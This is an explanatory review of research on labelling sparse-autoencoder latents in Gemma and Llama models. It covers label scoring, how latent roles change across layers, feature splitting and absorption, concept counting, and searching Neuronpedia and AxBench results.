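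Researchers who want to claim that a latent reflects something the model learned can check whether it recurs across training runs, because a high label score isn't enough evidence. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, some latents still got high detection scores, but a much smaller share of latents recurred. Training dozens of dictionaries for this check would take a lot of compute, but Gemma Scope 2 already includes repeat runs with different random starts. According to McDougall and colleagues, these runs cover one combination of width and sparsity at four layers of each model.

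## How labels change from the first layer to the last

The estimate that about half the labels are accurate comes from one of Gemma 2 9B's 42 layers, layer 31, so it doesn't show whether labels are equally good in the others. In the largest test, label scores barely change after the first few layers. The role of the latents changes much more, and near the end of the model, many are easier to describe by the text they make the model produce next than by the text that activates them.

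### Scores by layer

Paulo and colleagues tested Gemma 2 9B's wide residual-stream dictionaries at a range of depths, scoring labels for about 300 latents per layer. Median fuzzing and detection scores were lower in the earliest layers and roughly constant after that. OpenAI, by contrast, had the impression that GPT-2's neurons were harder to explain in later layers.

Individual labels vary far more than the medians. Paulo and colleagues print a layer 0 label about people, places and ideas that scores 0.56 on fuzzing. Another label from the same layer, about adjectives such as "experienced" and "skilled", scores 0.83, while a layer 40 label about verbs of necessity and opportunity scores only 0.59. The paper gives median simulation scores only for its whole sample, so they don't show whether scores on this token-by-token test change across layers in the same way.

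For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues plot label scores at four depths of Gemma 3 1B. They comment on how often latents fire, but not on depth. The four layers are probably 7, 13, 17 and 22 of 26, which the suite covers in most detail. If so, the plot leaves out the earliest layers, where EleutherAI's scores were lowest.

*From Input to Output* used another test and got a different ranking. It took 50 latents from each of five layers of Gemma 2 2B. To test a label describing what activates a latent, a language model wrote sentences that should activate the latent and others that should narrowly fail to. The input score is the harmonic mean of the two success rates. The output score tests a second label. It is the share of the latent's boost to next tokens that this label covers, minus a penalty for suppressed tokens that the label also covers.

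| Layer | Input score, first label | Output score, first label | Output score, revised label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.23 | 0.68 |
| 6 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| 12 | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| 18 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| 24 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.70 |

Here layer 0 has the best input labels. The language model, dictionary width and explainer all differ from EleutherAI's, but much of the disagreement may come from the different tests. A latent that fires on one word piece has a clear boundary, so near misses are easy to write and rarely activate it. In a detection test the same latent can do badly if the word piece is common, as the latent for "is" did. Texts about a topic are easy to tell from random texts, but the topic's boundary is less clear, so near misses may still activate its latent. So it isn't clear that early labels are worse in general.

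The first output labels were twice as good at layer 24 as at layer 0. After an agent revised them using further experiments, the difference almost vanished. This suggests that the low scores at layer 0 were at least partly due to the first labels and the test conditions, rather than to latents whose effects nobody could describe.

### What the latents respond to at each depth

The usual assumption is that early layers handle words and grammar while later ones handle meaning. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) repeats it as background, citing work from 2021. After reading through its latents, *From Input to Output* gives a similar account, with word pieces, capital letters and punctuation at layer 0, word associations at layer 6 and more abstract meanings at layer 18. That is an impression, not a count, and the paper's own examples are less orderly:

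| Layer | Neuronpedia's label | Tokens the latent promotes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Filenames in various contexts | "open", "sort", "docx" |
| 0 | Mswati III, monarch of Swaziland | "Prince", "Royal", "King" |
| 6 | Trucks and related vehicles | "load", "freight", "sleeper" |
| 12 | Currency and exchange rates | "Somalia", "Iraqi", "Mexican" |
| 18 | "Get it right" | "first", "attempt" |
| 24 | Eligible to qualify | "apply", "file" |

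Layer 0 already has a latent for a king. In Gemma 2 9B, the latent for the single word "plus" is at layer 24, more than halfway through the model. Neuronpedia's newer method produced the labels for layers 18 and 24, and its older method produced the others, so some of the change in wording comes from the method rather than the depth.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured the role of 100 random latents in each of Gemma 2 9B's 42 layers. They began with the 20 tokens that each latent's decoder direction promotes most. Their input score is the share of the latent's strongest activating tokens that appear in that list. For the output score, they raised the latent's activation while the model read "In my experience," and took the listed token that ranked highest as the next word. The score is the change in

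(1 − r/V) × p

where r is that token's rank, p is its probability, and V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary.

In the first half of the model, latents tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. In the layers between, both scores were low.

Early latent 9508 (layer 8) fires on "primary", and its direction also promotes "primary". But raising its activation to high strength made the model output "school" repeatedly instead, as if "primary" had just appeared in the text. Latent 8827 in layer 22 promotes "hair" without firing on it, and a moderate boost produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair. The promoted tokens listed for an early Gemma latent may therefore show the word it detects, not a word it makes the model output.

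Liu and Deng also found fewer latents tied to particular tokens in the middle layers of the Gemma models. In Gemma 2 9B, an average of about a quarter of latents have a decoder direction that promotes a coherent group of tokens. This share is high in the first layers, falls in the middle and rises again at the end. In Llama-3.1-8B it starts near zero and climbs to over 50% in the last layer. This difference fits the fact that Gemma uses the same vectors to read and predict tokens, while Llama uses separate ones. In Gemma, a latent that detects a word therefore also appears to promote that word.

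These results support the idea that latents are tied to input tokens in early layers and to output tokens in late layers. They don't show that latents in the middle layers are about topics, since a low score on both measures only means that a latent matches no particular set of tokens. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) offers some indirect support for that claim, as it found that latents from Gemma 2's middle layers were slightly better for classifying texts than early or late ones.

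Counts of single-word latents fit the usual picture less well. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* that 91% of GPT-2's single-word latents were in layer 0. In Gemma 2 9B, only 0.01% of layer 0's latents (one or two out of 16,384) were single-word, compared with 0.14% across the model overall.

Their rule is very strict, though. One word must fill at least 60% of a latent's top 20 activations, and the highest activation must exceed the second by at least 30% of its own value. A latent that fires about equally strongly on every "hair" would fail. The rule also excludes word pieces, and including them raises the GPT-2 count from 364 to 4,227. The Gemma figures are therefore a poor measure of how many early latents respond to words or parts of words. Even among the GPT-2 latents that passed, only 64% had a Neuronpedia label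 containing the word.

*ScopeSAE* (2026) chooses a layer for each token by how sensitive the model's prediction is to that layer. For token-level and syntactic patterns, 40% of the chosen layers were among the deepest three and 26% were among layers 3 to 5, which runs against the assumption that these patterns belong to early layers. But because the method selects for sensitivity, these figures don't measure the share of such latents in each layer.

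### Output latents

Latent 157 in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B shows why late latents are hard to label in the ordinary way. Raising its activation makes the model produce words about reputation, and it fires where such words are likely to come next. These contexts have no other simple description. A sentence about a restaurant and one about a politician might both lead up to "reputation" without sharing a word or a subject. The latent's label scored only 0.6 on detection.

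Paulo and colleagues call such latents output features. They point out that describing the activating text means working out what leads Gemma to predict a word about reputation, while describing the output only requires noticing which words become more likely. Neuronpedia's "say" labels are meant for the same kind of latent.

Output descriptions also matter for steering. Arad and colleagues found that steering was two to three times more effective when they chose latents with high output scores.

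### Scoring a label by intervention

Detection can't test whether "reputation" is a good description of what latent 157 does, so Paulo and colleagues devised intervention scoring, which boosts the latent and checks whether the label becomes easier to guess from what the model writes.

For each latent they took 40 prompts and cut each one off at the first token that activates the latent. Ten went to the explainer, Llama 3.1 8B, which saw the tokens whose probability rose most under the intervention and wrote a label. For each of the other 30, Gemma wrote up to eight more tokens, once normally and once with the latent's activation raised. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B then read each passage, followed by a statement that it contains an amplified amount of something, and the pipeline recorded how probable the label was as the missing word or phrase. The score is

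S = average of [log p(label | text with intervention) − log p(label | normal text)]

Suppose the scorer gives "reputation" a probability of 1 in 1,000 after the normal text and 1 in 100 after the altered text. That prompt contributes log 10, or about 2.3. A label unrelated to the latent's effect should score about zero.

The strength of the intervention has to be the same for every latent. With a strong enough push, almost any latent can make the model repeat one word, as happened with "school", and a label naming that word would get an excellent score. It would say little about what the latent does at normal strength. Paulo and colleagues measure strength by how far the intervention shifts the model's next-token probabilities:

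strength = average over prompts of Σ qₜ log(qₜ / pₜ)

where pₜ is the normal probability of token t and qₜ is its probability under the intervention. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if nothing changes. They adjust each latent's boost until the result is within about 10% of a chosen target.

The average score rises with depth, probably because later latents are closer to the output. Being close to the output isn't enough for a high score, since latents from a random dictionary have uninterpretable effects even in late layers. The test does favour direct effects, because it covers only eight tokens and would miss a latent whose effect appears 50 tokens later.

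At layer 32, intervention scores correlate slightly negatively with fuzzing scores, so latents with poor ordinary labels tend to have somewhat clearer effects on the output. Paulo and colleagues found little correlation in early layers, where all intervention scores are small. They also found little in layer 41, but couldn't identify why. Deleting every late-layer latent with a low fuzzing score would remove some that have a clear effect, though a weak correlation at one depth doesn't show that most badly labelled latents are output latents.

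### Labels written from the output side

Gur-Arieh and colleagues write labels from two kinds of output evidence. For VocabProj, they compute which tokens a latent's direction promotes and suppresses, and give the explainer the top and bottom 50. This requires no example text. For TokenChange, they run 32 random prompts through the model, hold the latent at a high activation, and list the tokens whose scores change most. Unlike VocabProj, TokenChange includes the effect of later layers.

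Output evidence can change the meaning of a label. One latent fires on sentences about competition in business and finance, and it promotes words about war. It seems to be for phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither the input nor the output evidence suggests alone. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the input and output labels of 100 Gemma Scope latents whose labels had passed both their input and output tests. The labels were similar for 41% of the latents. For 23% they described different parts of one larger meaning, for another 23% the output label was more general, and for 13% they had no clear relation. *From Input to Output* found that input and output meanings differed even more often, for 71% of 215 latents.

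Ordinary labels usually do better on the input test, while output labels usually do better on the output test. Combining the evidence improves results on both tests. On Gemma 2 2B, the best combinations beat the best single method by 6 to 10 points on each.

The results for Llama Scope's MLP dictionaries show that the way of combining the evidence matters:

| Evidence for the label | Passed input test | Passed output test |
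|---|---|---|
| Activating examples | 56.4% | 49.6% |
| VocabProj | 20.2% | 48.2% |
| TokenChange | 25.4% | 53.1% |
| Examples and TokenChange in one prompt | 65.8% | 48.9% |
| All three in one prompt | 62.7% | 51.6% |
| Three separate labels joined together | 39.1% | 55.5% |

The margins of error are about 3 points, so most of the differences on the output test are small, but those on the input test are large. Giving the explainer both examples and token changes added 9 points, while joining three finished labels lost 17, perhaps because the model writing the test sentences also followed the parts about output. A catalogue could avoid this by storing the input and output descriptions in separate fields. The score in the first row is also much higher than the 30.3% for Llama Scope's residual stream, so that poor result doesn't apply to the whole suite.

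VocabProj labels do better on the output test in later layers, as the results on latent roles would suggest. For Gemma's residual stream, a label based on both output methods scored only 3.5 points below an ordinary label on the input test, so it could be a substitute that takes less compute. In the Llama dictionaries above, the gap was 34 points. Gemma uses the same token vectors for input and output, which may help, but GPT-2 does too, and its gap was 15 points.

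### Latents thought to be dead

Output evidence doesn't depend on finding text that activates a latent, so it can also be used to label latents that appear dead. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 latents from Gemma 2 2B that had no activations on Neuronpedia. For each one, Gemini wrote 150 sentences based on the output labels, and a program made 1,450 random combinations of the promoted and suppressed tokens. A latent counted as revived if any of these 1,600 prompts activated it.

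The prompts revived 491 residual-stream latents and 85 MLP latents. The reported rates are 62% and 9.1%, although 491 would be about 53% if the sample was split evenly between the two sites, as described in the paper. One of the revived latents, 64628 in layer 23, had an output label about gaming. It fired on a line about player choices and branching narratives, and boosting it made the model write about games.

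Most revivals are less convincing, because in 73% of them the successful prompt was only the special token that opens a text, followed by one other token. Gemma rarely has so little context in ordinary use, so a latent that fires on such a prompt may never fire on a normal sentence. Sentences written by Gemini revived just 70 latents (12% of the revivals), and these are the best evidence that a latent missing from a catalogue can respond to recognisable text. Trying 1,600 unrelated prompts on each latent would show how many of the others fired by chance.

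## The same concept under several latents

A Gemma Scope dictionary with 131,072 latents can have eight times as many labels as one with 16,384, but it probably doesn't cover eight times as many concepts. Some of the extra latents respond to concepts the smaller dictionary lacks, while others split up concepts it already has. Dictionaries for neighbouring layers also repeat many of the same concepts under different index numbers.

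### Label scores in wider dictionaries

Labels for Gemma 2 9B score slightly higher in the wider dictionary. These are the medians from Paulo and colleagues, with the interquartile range in brackets:

| Width | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.73 (0.63–0.83) | 0.70 (0.59–0.79) |
| 131,072 | 0.76 (0.67–0.86) | 0.74 (0.63–0.85) |

The gains are small compared with the spread among latents in either dictionary, but they are probably real. If each median comes from about 500 latents, the difference in detection has a margin of error of about 0.02. With 100 latents per dictionary, the margin would be about 0.05, and researchers could easily miss a difference of 0.04.

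*SAEBench* covers a larger range of widths, from 16,384 to about a million latents, at selected layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Label scores rose consistently with width in both models, but McDougall and colleagues found no significant effect of width in the residual-stream dictionaries for Gemma 3 1B.

These findings are compatible if width has a small effect that comes mainly from how rarely latents fire. Latents in wider dictionaries fire less often on average, and McDougall and colleagues found that rarer latents are slightly easier to label. Their training penalty had also removed the most frequent latents, which may have left less for extra width to improve. Their labelling method also differed, because they gave their explainer both activating and non-activating texts, whereas EleutherAI gave its explainer only activating ones.

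The scoring method also favours narrow concepts. Almost no random text mentions Brexit, so a scorer can easily separate texts about Brexit from random ones. A label about political movements in general is harder to apply, even if it describes its latent equally well. Part of the gain in scores for wide dictionaries may therefore come from narrower concepts rather than better labels. Paulo and colleagues cite earlier work in which a significant fraction of labels did not distinguish a latent from others with similar directions. They expect scores that rely heavily on activating texts to become less precise as dictionaries grow.

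Other results in *SAEBench* get worse with width, including scores on a test that depends on how many latents share a concept. The test starts with a classifier trained only on texts about male professors and female nurses, so that it learns to use gender as well as profession. The researchers then switch off the 20 latents most tied to gender and check whether the classifier can now identify profession without relying on gender. This works well only if those 20 latents carry most of what the dictionary represents about gender. In Gemma Scope, scores on this test fall as width increases.

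*SAEBench* suggests that splitting may be responsible for the decline in wider dictionaries. Another possible cause is that switching off 20 latents removes a smaller fraction of a wider dictionary. But in the researchers' own dictionaries, the decline persisted for most training methods when they varied the number of latents switched off from 5 to 500.

### Splitting in Llama Scope

Splitting means that one latent in a narrow dictionary corresponds to several more specific latents in a wider one. To look for it, He and colleagues compared the directions of latents using cosine similarity:

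cos(a, b) = a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular, and −1 if they are opposite. It ignores length, so it compares what two latents add to the model's activations, regardless of how much they add.

The researchers started with a latent from the narrow layer 15 dictionary that fires on major historical events, especially harmful ones. They collected the latents most similar to it: six from the same dictionary, six from another narrow dictionary trained by an older method, and 24 from the wide dictionary. GPT-4o described the texts that activate each of these 36 latents most strongly. All of them concerned wars, pandemics, natural disasters or other threats to people. On a two-dimensional map of their directions, the latents formed smaller groups, with large-scale wars in one area and climate change, pandemics and financial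 crises in others.

The example shows that a wide dictionary can have many latents for one broad theme, but it doesn't show that one latent split into 24. He et al. chose to collect 24 neighbours, four times as many as from each narrow dictionary, which matches the ratio of the widths. If they had collected 50, they might have found 50 latents about threats.

To check that the similarity was more than chance, they calculated how close two directions could get if a dictionary's directions were random. For F directions in a space of D dimensions, the bound is

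ε = √(12 ln F / D)

The chance that any pair exceeds ε is about 2/F. Llama's activation vectors have 4,096 numbers, so ε is 0.174 for the narrow dictionary and 0.186 for the wide one. When He and colleagues generated random directions, the most similar pair reached about half of ε, with a similarity of 0.09 at the narrow width and 0.10 at the wide one. The least similar pair among the 36 latents had a similarity of 0.28.

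Random directions are a weak baseline, though. A language model's activations don't spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions, so even unrelated latents may be more similar to each other than random directions are. Randomly chosen latents from the same dictionaries would make a fairer comparison.

A similarity of 0.28 is also far from duplication, since it corresponds to an angle of about 74 degrees. *DECODE* used a default cut-off of 0.40 when looking for pairs that divide a concept arbitrarily, such as the latents for "sta" and "state". He and colleagues warn that cosine similarity does not directly measure similarity of meaning. Their cluster is better described as a group of related concepts than as 36 copies of one.

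### Splitting a letter in two

The concept of threats to humanity has no agreed boundary, so nobody can say exactly how many latents it should have. Spelling is easier to check, and *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) studies how Gemma Scope's residual-stream dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B represent the first letter of a word.

The researchers gave Gemma prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T", with other words as further examples, and recorded its activations on the word to be spelled. For each letter they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that looks for one direction in the activations. They used these directions as references and searched the dictionaries for latents that also detected a word's first letter.

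To detect splitting, they trained a second classifier on the activations of only the k most useful latents and increased k one step at a time. They scored it by F1, the combination of precision and recall that *DECODE* also used. If adding a latent raised F1 by more than 0.03, they counted the concept as split.

In the layer 0 dictionary with 16,384 latents, two latents detect words that start with L. Latent 7112 fires on those with a lower-case "l", and latent 7657 on those with a capital. Adding the second latent raised F1 by about 0.08, and each further latent added less than 0.01. Splitting was more common in dictionaries with fewer active latents per token.

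This kind of splitting does little harm to a catalogue, because both latents are easy to recognise and someone studying capital letters would prefer them separate. But the split shows that even a single narrow dictionary can contain the same concept twice.

### Absorption

The same experiment showed a more serious problem. In the layer 3 dictionary with 16,384 latents, latent 6510 appears to detect words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It doesn't fire on "short", even though Gemma can spell the word and the probe classifies its first letter correctly. Latent 1085, which responds to "short" and variants such as "SHORT", fires instead.

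Latent 1085 also carries information about the letter S. Its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's direction for S, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fires about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 does on other S words, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction to the residual stream.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed that Gemma uses this information by switching off one latent at a time and measuring how far the correct letter's score fell relative to the average score of the other 25 letters. The effect was more than 6 for latent 1085 and well below 0.5 for every other latent. When they removed the S direction from latent 1085 and repeated the test, the effect disappeared, so the latent for "short" had absorbed part of the concept "starts with S".

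Training encourages this because it saves activations. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and t the direction for "short", both of length 1 and perpendicular. The activation vector is s + t for "short" and s for other words that start with S. Chanin and colleagues consider two latents with these weights:

| Latent | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| "Starts with S" | s − δt | s |
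| "Short" | t | t + δs |

The number δ sets the degree of absorption, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). On "short", the S latent fires with strength 1 − δ and the "short" latent with strength 1, so the reconstruction is

(1 − δ)s + (t + δs) = s + t

The result is exact whatever the value of δ. The average total activation, however, is

p_short(2 − δ) + p_other

where p_short is how often "short" occurs and p_other is how often other S words occur. This total gets smaller as δ rises. With the frequencies from their small simulation, 5% for the specific concept and 20% for the general one alone, complete absorption lowers it from 0.30 to 0.25. A training method that penalises total activation will therefore favour absorption.

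Gemma Scope's penalty counts active latents, so in this example absorption doesn't reduce it until the S latent stops firing, but the end result is the same. Chanin and colleagues also saw absorption in a simulation with no penalty, where the dictionary could use only a fixed average number of latents per input.

Absorption can be partial. When the strength of the general concept varied slightly in the simulation, its latent still fired alongside the specific one, but at 0.22 instead of 1.00. Absorption can also occur when the specific concept sometimes appears without the general one. When this happened 5% of the time, the general latent's activation dropped to 0.67 on cases with both concepts.

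### How absorption varies between dictionaries

To measure absorption across Gemma Scope, Chanin and colleagues looked for words whose first letter the probe recognised but on which none of the letter's main latents fired. They counted a word as absorbed if one other latent, pointing at least slightly in the probe's direction, clearly had the largest effect on Gemma's spelling. The absorption rate is

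absorbed words / words the probe classifies correctly

Every dictionary they tested had some absorption, including ones they trained themselves for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and none matched the probes. In Gemma Scope, the rate was higher in wider dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents per token, with no obvious pattern by layer. Allowing more active latents isn't a simple fix, because the main letter latents then find more of the right words but also fire on more wrong ones.

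The rate is probably an underestimate, since it leaves out partial absorption and cases in which several latents absorb the feature together. It also can't cover layers after 17, because by then Gemma has moved the letter information from the word to the position where it outputs its answer, so switching off a latent at the word no longer has much effect.

*SAEBench* replaces the switching-off step with a direct measure of how much each latent contributes to the probe's direction:

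absorption score = A / (A + M)

M is the contribution of the letter's main latents and A is that of the others. If the main latents contribute 2 units and the others 3, the score is 0.6. This version covers partial absorption and works at any layer. It, too, shows more absorption in wider Gemma Scope dictionaries.

The rise in label scores is compatible with the rise in absorption, because a latent that fires only on "short" is easy to label and adds a good score to the average. The label of latent 6510 is then broader than what the latent covers, but a detection test would rarely reveal this because "short" is only a small share of the words that start with S.

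First letters are a convenient test case for absorption, but they provide little evidence of how often it affects the concepts people usually look up. That depends on how often a specific case, such as Paris among cities, gets its own latent, which spelling results can't establish for geography or medicine.

Changing the type of dictionary may help more than changing its width. *SAEBench* found that absorption worsened only slightly with width in Matryoshka dictionaries, which learn broad and specific concepts in nested groups of latents. Gemma Scope 2 uses Matryoshka training, but McDougall and colleagues still list whether it resolves splitting as an open question. Paulo and colleagues recommend transcoders over autoencoders for other reasons, but found about as much absorption in both, although the results were noisy.

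### New concepts or new combinations

He et al. argue that extra width also adds concepts. Llama Scope's wide layer 15 dictionary has a latent that fires only on Brexit, while the closest latent in the smaller dictionaries concerns historical movements in general. They conclude that the wide dictionary learned a new concept rather than just a common combination of latents the narrow one already had.

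The closest single latent doesn't show whether a few latents together could represent the same concept, for example ones for Britain, the European Union and leaving an organisation. A useful test would allow only a handful of latents, because 32,768 directions in a 4,096-dimensional space can almost certainly add up to any direction.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained a second sparse autoencoder, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of an existing dictionary instead of on a language model's activations. The meta-SAE approximates each latent's direction using a small number of parts. Chanin and colleagues give an example from earlier work with the method, in which a latent for Einstein broke down into "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

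Leask and colleagues found that latents in a wide dictionary often decompose into combinations of latents from a smaller one, so the wide dictionary does recombine concepts the smaller one already has. But when they combined dictionaries of different sizes, they also found that the smaller ones are incomplete. McDougall and colleagues also treat it as established that dictionaries completely miss some concepts that wider ones capture.

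So each account is right for some latents, and the Brexit latent could belong to either group. Even if it is a combination, it may be useful, because a researcher who wants to know when Llama is processing text about Brexit would rather watch one latent than three, two of which also fire on other European news. Leask and colleagues therefore suggest choosing a dictionary size to suit the task, or looking for a different method of finding the model's basic units.

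### Repeats from layer to layer

A concept can repeat across layers as well as across dictionary widths. A direction that layer 10 writes to the residual stream is often still there at layer 11, so the dictionary for each layer can learn its own latent for it. The explainer then labels the two latents separately.

In their comparison of transcoders with autoencoders, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose call this repetition a waste of computing power. Citing *Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024), a paper on matching latents between layers, they state that residual-stream dictionaries from nearby layers learn very similar latents, while MLP dictionaries from nearby layers learn separate sets. This makes sense because an MLP dictionary is trained only on what one layer adds, not on everything accumulated in the residual stream. A count of repeats in the residual stream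 would therefore not apply to a whole suite.

A concept may also be spread over several layers, with no single latent representing all of it. McDougall and colleagues give this as a reason for training dictionaries that cover several layers at once. To save computing time, they initialised these larger dictionaries with latents from the trained single-layer ones. When they simply joined the first part of each layer's dictionary, they got redundant latents that represented "more or less the same concept" on different layers.

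Their solution was to work through the layers in order, starting with the earliest. Each time they chose a latent, they found the latents most similar to it in the later dictionaries and marked those off, so that they would not choose them as well. The measure of similarity was

similarity = d_early · e_late

where d_early is the decoder direction of the earlier latent and e_late is the encoder direction of the later one. The product is large when the earlier latent adds something to the residual stream that the later latent is set up to detect. Comparing two decoder directions, as He and colleagues did, would only show that the latents write similar things.

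McDougall and colleagues report that this gave much better coverage. The directions changed during further training but stayed fairly close to their starting values, which suggests the chosen latents were a good starting point.

The procedure doesn't count duplicates, however. As described, the rule marks off the most similar later latent, no matter how low the similarity, so it would mark one off even for a concept that appears in only one layer. That does little harm when the aim is to start training from a varied set. For a catalogue, a researcher would need to set a minimum similarity and check that latents above it share a meaning.

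### Why labels can't be counted as concepts

Llama Scope's 21 million latents include much repetition by design. Every site has a narrow and a wide dictionary for the same activations, and keeping only the wide ones leaves 16.8 million latents. In each layer, the MLP dictionary and the transcoder both reconstruct the MLP's output. Dropping the transcoders as well leaves 12.6 million latents, which still include any repetition within a dictionary or between layers.

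How much further the number would fall depends on what counts as a match. Take the 32 wide residual-stream dictionaries, with 4.2 million latents in total, and suppose that a share m of each layer's latents match one in the layer before. The number left after removing the matches is

131,072 × (1 + 31 × (1 − m))

If m is 0.5, about 2.2 million latents remain, and if it is 0.9, about 540,000 remain. These values are only illustrations, but a researcher could raise m from one to the other by loosening the similarity cut-off. A strict cut-off would count two versions of the same latent as different concepts, while a loose one might merge the concepts of war and pandemics.

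*Tree SAE* (2026), a paper on a training method for concepts that form hierarchies, measures redundancy without choosing a similarity cut-off. It averages the cosine similarity between each latent and its closest neighbour in the same dictionary. A high average suggests that several latents represent the same information. This is useful for comparing dictionaries, but it doesn't give the number of distinct concepts, because many loosely related pairs could produce the same average as a few near-copies.

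Removing duplicate latents wouldn't be enough to count the concepts accurately. Absorption leaves part of a concept inside latents with other labels, and a narrow dictionary misses some concepts. Training a dictionary again can also divide the same region of activation space differently, so two equally good dictionaries could give different concept counts.

Google DeepMind's total of more than 30 million for Gemma Scope is also a count of latents. Counting concepts would require, among other steps, matching latents between adjacent layers and measuring how much a dictionary misses, which McDougall and colleagues list as open problems for Gemma Scope 2. The findings of Leask and colleagues suggest that even if both were solved, the count would depend on the level of detail. Brexit could be counted as one concept, as three, or as part of a larger one, and the dictionaries provide no basis for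 choosing between these.

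## Looking up a concept in a labelled suite

A researcher who wants to study how Gemma represents superheroes has to find the right latents among millions. Neuronpedia lets them search by label or by running a text through the model, and the two methods can return different latents.

### One query, two searches

A search by text ranks latents by their strongest activation. Visitors can restrict the results to certain layers, or select particular tokens and rank latents by their total activation on those. Neuronpedia's documentation gives the example of a sentence about Dickens's *Great Expectations*, run through GPT-2. With the title selected, the top result is a latent that fires on "Great". A text activates latents for everything in it, so visitors still have to work out which ones represent the intended concept.

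*ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that combines both kinds of search. It uses Neuronpedia's labels for the narrow residual-stream dictionaries of Gemma 2 2B, which have about 426,000 latents across 26 layers. An embedding model turns the query and every label into vectors, and the tool ranks the labels by cosine similarity to the query. To suggest a layer, the tool ranks the layers by how many of the top 10, 100 and 1,000 matches come from each, then averages each layer's three ranks.

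An expert using the tool searched for "superhero" in layer 11 and found latent 6610, labelled "references to superhero characters and their narratives". The latent fired strongly on superhero names. When the expert raised its activation, Gemma completed "My favorite hero is" with names such as "Dr. Strange".

The expert then searched by activation for other latents that fire on words such as "Superman" and "Batman". One result, latent 12945, fired most strongly on unrelated texts. Another, latent 9638, was more useful, and the expert would have missed it by stopping at the latent with the best label. It fired on Harry Potter but not on Hercules or Sun Wukong, the Monkey King of Chinese legend, so it seems to represent characters from entertainment franchises.

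Search by text has a drawback that average label scores hide. Latents that fire often appear in more results, and they tend to be harder to interpret. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, therefore recommend weighting each latent's label score s by how often the latent fires, f:

weighted score = Σfs / Σf

Suppose 99 latents each fire on 0.1% of tokens and score 0.8, while one fires on 10% of tokens and scores 0.5. The plain average is 0.80, but the average weighted by firing frequency is 0.65. The weighted average is closer to what a visitor sees after entering a text.

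### Why a search can fail

A search can find nothing useful for at least four reasons. Texts with and without the concept can help distinguish between these reasons. The main tool is a linear probe trained on the model's activations.

| Possible cause | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| The model doesn't represent the concept | Probes fail on the model's activations at every layer |
| The dictionary lacks the concept | A probe works on the activations but not on the dictionary's reconstruction of them |
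| The latent has a wrong or vague label | One latent separates the texts well, but a search by label doesn't return it |
| The concept is spread over several latents | No single latent separates the texts well, but a small group does |

None of this evidence is conclusive. The model might represent a concept in a way that a linear probe can't detect, and a successful probe doesn't prove that the model uses the information. A group of latents might also succeed by approximating a concept that the dictionary lacks.

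Examples of vague labels are easy to find. In Llama Scope's wide layer 17 dictionary, latent 83330 promotes "search" more strongly than any other token, but Neuronpedia labels it "inquiries about searching and exploring various places or meanings". A visitor who looks up "search" might not see this latent near the top of the results.

Google DeepMind's negative results from 2025 show how the other causes can combine. Smith and colleagues trained classifiers to detect harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The training data included harmful and harmless requests, some disguised with jailbreaks (wording meant to get around a model's safety training). The researchers then tested the classifiers on different datasets and jailbreaks.

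A linear probe on the layer 20 activations had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on new data, so the activations contained the information. The best single latent did much worse, even on the training data, so a better label wouldn't have solved the problem. Groups of 5 to 20 latents came close to the probe on familiar data but did clearly worse on new data. The dictionary had also lost some information, since a probe on its reconstructions scored 0.048 lower on new data.

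Smith and colleagues could not determine why no single latent was enough. Harmful intent may not be a basic concept for Gemma, or the dictionary may have learned the simpler concepts behind it badly. Training the dictionaries further on chat data closed about half the gap to the probe. The team deprioritized fundamental research on sparse autoencoders, though Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 that December.

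### AxBench

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of whether labels lead to the right latents. In November 2024 they downloaded Gemma Scope labels from Neuronpedia, most of them written by GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4o mini. They sampled 500 labels from each of four residual-stream dictionaries, for layers 10 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B. They treated each label as a concept and tested whether its latent could detect that concept in text and steer the chat version of Gemma towards it.

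For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote responses that contained it, and Gemma's ordinary responses served as negative examples. Methods that need training got 144 examples per concept. The detection test used about 72 others and included near misses, in which a related word appears in a different sense.

For steering, Gemma answered everyday instructions while each method pushed it towards the concept. A judge model gave 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (c), following the instruction (i) and writing fluently (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

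score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Marks of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any part makes the whole score zero. These are the averages over the four dictionaries:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Latent chosen by measured detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | Not tested |
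| Latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA | Not tested | 0.615 |

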